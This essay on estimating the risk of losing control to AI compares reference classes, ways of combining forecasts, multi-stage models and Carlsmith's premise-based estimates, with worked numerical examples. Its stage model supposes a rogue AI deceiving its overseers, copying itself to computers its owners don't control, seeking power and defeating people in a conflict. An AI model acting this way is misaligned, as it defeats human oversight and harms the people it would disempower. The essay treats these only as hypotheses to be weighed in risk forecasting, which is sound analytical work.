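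All three classes have some nearly complete records and some with large gaps. Airlines know how many passengers board, but whether an invention counts as "threatening" depends on who is asked. Historians can list most wars between states, but not the peoples who disappeared without leaving a record.

Missing cases can bias an estimate in either direction. Unrecorded failures make introduced species and coup plotters look more successful than they are, and conquest looks less deadly than it was because some exterminations were never recorded. Adding cases without asking which ones are missing may only make a forecaster more confident in a biased estimate.

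#### A record of successful prediction

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't. Hanson thought the inside and outside views differed only by degree. He cared whether the categories behind a forecast were well grounded and had worked well for other people. On this view, "rail project" is a good category because planners have used it successfully, while "self-improving intelligence" hasn't yet proved useful.

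Choosing the class with the best predictive record favors tools, but mainly for repeated, well-understood cases such as road costs and airline accidents. The record for organisms is mixed. The tens rule did badly outside the data that inspired it, while the number of times people introduce a species predicts its success fairly well. The rival-agent class has long records of wars and coups, but they are much better for estimating how often wars happen than for predicting a particular one. Nobody has been able to test any of the classes on a loss of control to AI, since there hasn't been one.

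A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability. One reports it exactly, and the other never gives a number below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of being ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, another standard rule.

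Estimates based on the tool class are particularly hard to judge by a forecaster's track record, because they tend to be the lowest. If one forecaster uses the class to reach 0.1% and another says 1%, no realistic record of their other forecasts will show which of them is better at estimating such rare events.

### Weighting the classes

Since no class meets all four criteria, Muehlhauser recommends using several and weighting them by relevance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of loss of control over some fixed period is 0.1% if AI behaves like a tool, 2% if it behaves like an organism and 10% if it behaves like a rival agent. A forecaster gives these possibilities weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The weighted average is

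0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.06% + 0.6% + 1% = 1.66%

The rival-agent class accounts for 60% of the estimated risk with a tenth of the weight, while the tool class accounts for less than 4% even though it has most of the weight.

The forecaster could instead take the geometric mean of odds, weighted by raising each class's odds to the power of its weight before multiplying. This gives odds of about 0.004, or a probability of 0.4%. The two methods also respond very differently to changes in the inputs:

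| Change to the example | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66% | 0.39% |
| Tool rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 1.61% | 0.10% |
| Rival-agent rate rises from 10% to 20% | 2.66% | 0.43% |
| Ten points of weight move from tools to rival agents | 2.65% | 0.63% |

A forecaster who uses the average should worry most about the rate and weight of the most dangerous class. Using the geometric mean requires knowing whether the safest class is very safe or extremely safe, which can't be determined from a record with no disasters.

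#### When is each method right?

The weighted average is right if exactly one of the classes describes AI and each weight is the probability that its class is that one. For example, a mushroom might have a 60% chance of belonging to a species that kills 0.1% of the people who eat it, a 30% chance of belonging to one that kills 2%, and a 10% chance of belonging to one that kills 10%. Anyone who eats it has a 1.66% chance of dying, which is the weighted average, and the geometric mean would give the wrong answer.

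The geometric mean is better suited to combining the opinions of several people who have each considered the whole question using different evidence. If a new finding triples everyone's odds, it also triples the combined odds, as it should. In tests on large sets of questions with known answers, the geometric mean has generally been more accurate than the plain average. But those tests covered ordinary forecasts rather than extinction, and the forecasters weren't choosing between incompatible theories.

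*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against making the geometric mean of odds the standard method. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 1%, another gives 10%, and you don't know which to trust. The average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If you think one of them understands the subject and the other doesn't, 5.5% is the right answer. If you think each knows something the other has missed, the case for 3.2% is stronger.

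Averaging usually makes more sense for the tool, organism and rival-agent classes, because they are competing accounts of how AI will behave. If Freitas-Groff's classes are competing accounts too, then 3.75% summarizes his inputs better than his other overall result, 0.03%, though choosing it doesn't make those inputs more accurate.

#### What the weights leave out

The average also assumes that the three classes cover every possibility. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will resemble none of them, and reduces the other weights in proportion. The three classes then contribute 1.33 percentage points and the remaining 20% could contribute anywhere from 0 to 20, so the total is between 1.33% and 21.33%. Past cases can't narrow this range, because it comes from the possibility that they don't apply.

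Evidence about AI should change the weights. If researchers observed behavior that was four times as likely from a rival agent as from a tool or an organism, the weights on tools, organisms and rival agents would shift from 60, 30 and 10 to about 46, 23 and 31. The estimated risk would rise from 1.66% to 3.6%, even though the historical rate for each class stayed the same.

Muehlhauser also recommends adjusting the combined estimate for anything that none of the classes covers. His example is a visitor to San Francisco who picks a Thai restaurant using online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Asian food. The visitor then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. The reviews are still good evidence about the restaurant, but not about this dinner.

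Forecasters can easily adjust for the same feature of AI twice. Someone who gives the rival-agent class extra weight because AI can plan, for example, shouldn't raise the final estimate again for the same reason.

### Using one class for each stage

A forecaster could combine the classes by using each for the part of the problem it fits best. Losing control to a rogue AI system might require that people's oversight fails, that the system establishes itself on computers its owners don't control, and that it wins the conflict that follows. The forecaster could estimate the chance that oversight fails from the record of technologies, the chance of establishment from the record of organisms, and the chance of winning from the record of rival agents.

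Suppose each of the three records gives a 20% chance for its stage. Multiplying them gives 0.8%, which would be correct if the stages were independent. They probably aren't, because the abilities that help a system deceive its overseers would also help it hide its copies and defeat its opponents.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes extremely capable. An extremely capable system has an 80% chance of succeeding at each stage, and a less capable one has a 5% chance. The overall chance at each stage is still 20%, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. But the chance of succeeding at all three is

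0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 10.25%

This is almost 13 times the first answer, even though each stage considered separately looks the same as before.

A system that gets past its overseers is probably one of the extremely capable ones, so its chance of establishing itself is 65%, not 20%. If it establishes itself, its chance of winning the conflict is 79%. Multiplying these two figures by the 20% chance of getting past the overseers gives the right answer, about 10%. Multiplying works as long as the probability at each stage takes account of what has already happened.

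The historical record doesn't give us those later probabilities. Ecologists know how often introduced mammals establish themselves, but none of those mammals planned a way past quarantine, and no recorded coup involved plotters who had already copied themselves around the world.

Dependence between the stages can also lower the risk. A failure of oversight might alarm people enough to secure their computers, reducing the chance of establishment to 5%. If the other two stages each had a 20% chance, the combined chance would be 0.2%. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether an early failure is mainly a sign of a capable system or mainly a warning that people will act on.

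#### A political forecast that went wrong

*Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's original reasoning implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

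A 2% chance may have been a reasonable forecast in August. The mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already won four times would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage. The sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump won enough delegates to avoid it.

AI might skip stages too. If people gradually handed important decisions to AI systems and could no longer take them back, they would lose control without a security failure or conflict. A forecaster who uses the three stages should add a separate estimate for this route.

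People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Ten stages with a 90% chance each give an overall probability of only 35%.

### Models built from premises

For events that are really new, Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes but draw only loose, qualitative conclusions. Carlsmith goes further and gives a probability for each premise of an argument about AI, assuming the earlier premises are true. All of these probabilities concern the period up to 2070.

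| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning AI systems that understand power, and can afford to | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
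| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The first five premises give a 5.4% chance of a permanent loss of control, and all six give a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean roughly a drastic loss in how good humanity's future could be, which can happen without extinction. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

These premises are about AI itself, so critics can say exactly which one they reject. But most of the numbers aren't based on a record of past cases. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns his argument into an interactive model and includes probabilities from other researchers who reviewed the argument. Their median result was 9.15%. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept his way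 of dividing up the problem.

Carlsmith warned that a chain of premises can mislead because people may not update enough when they imagine the earlier premises being true. He also called his figure a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because some catastrophes wouldn't need every premise. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement between the two estimates is weak support, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

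#### Does disaster need six things to go wrong?

The way a model divides up the problem can matter more than the numbers in it. In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe happens only if six things are all true. Other writers argue that people will survive only if a series of things all go right, such as solving several technical problems in time. Suppose someone with no firm opinion puts 80% on each of six steps, which gives a 26% chance that all six happen. The chance of catastrophe is then 26% if catastrophe requires all six steps, but 74% if survival requires them.

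Those who think safety needs many successes expect AI to be very hard to align and expect many groups to build it, any one of which could cause a disaster. Their opponents point out that humanity survived earlier dangers without ever having a complete plan. Arithmetic can't settle which side is right, so a careful forecaster would try the calculation both ways.

Adding uncertainty to the premises can also make the risk look smaller than it is. When the interactive model replaced Carlsmith's single numbers with increasingly wide ranges, the median estimate fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean hardly changed, because a few very high estimates balanced the many low ones. The mean is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, so being less certain about the premises doesn't justify spending less.

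#### Combining premises with base rates

Carlsmith's estimate already includes a rough allowance for the outside view. He felt that his argument described one very specific way things could go, and that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were unusually worried about it.

A forecaster with doubts like these can also use a reference class of past predictions to help decide how far to trust an argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* considers several such classes, including past arguments about extinction and past forecasts of transformative technology. It suggests that warnings of disaster often underestimate how much people will do to prevent it, as when the Cold War powers avoided a nuclear war. But some predicted dangers may have passed only because people took the warnings seriously, so a failed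 prediction isn't always evidence that the danger was small.

The interactive model combines the two kinds of estimate by giving each a weight. At a workshop, participants suggested equal weights for Carlsmith's premises and the outside views. This is simple, but it risks counting the same evidence twice, and the average hides why the estimates differ.

A forecaster could also use premises to estimate the chance that AI becomes a rival agent, and then use the record of rivals to estimate what happens next. Carlsmith's first four premises imply a 13.5% chance that AI systems seek power and do enormous damage. For his fifth, he estimates a 40% chance that they would then take over, which puts the overall chance of losing control at 5.4%. About half of attempted coups succeed, and using that rate instead of 40% would raise the overall estimate to 6.8%.

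The close agreement is partly luck, because seizing one government for a week is much easier than permanently taking power from nearly everyone. Like the stages, the fifth premise depends on capability. A system that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would probably be a stronger opponent than the average group of plotters, although by then people would also know that they had an opponent.
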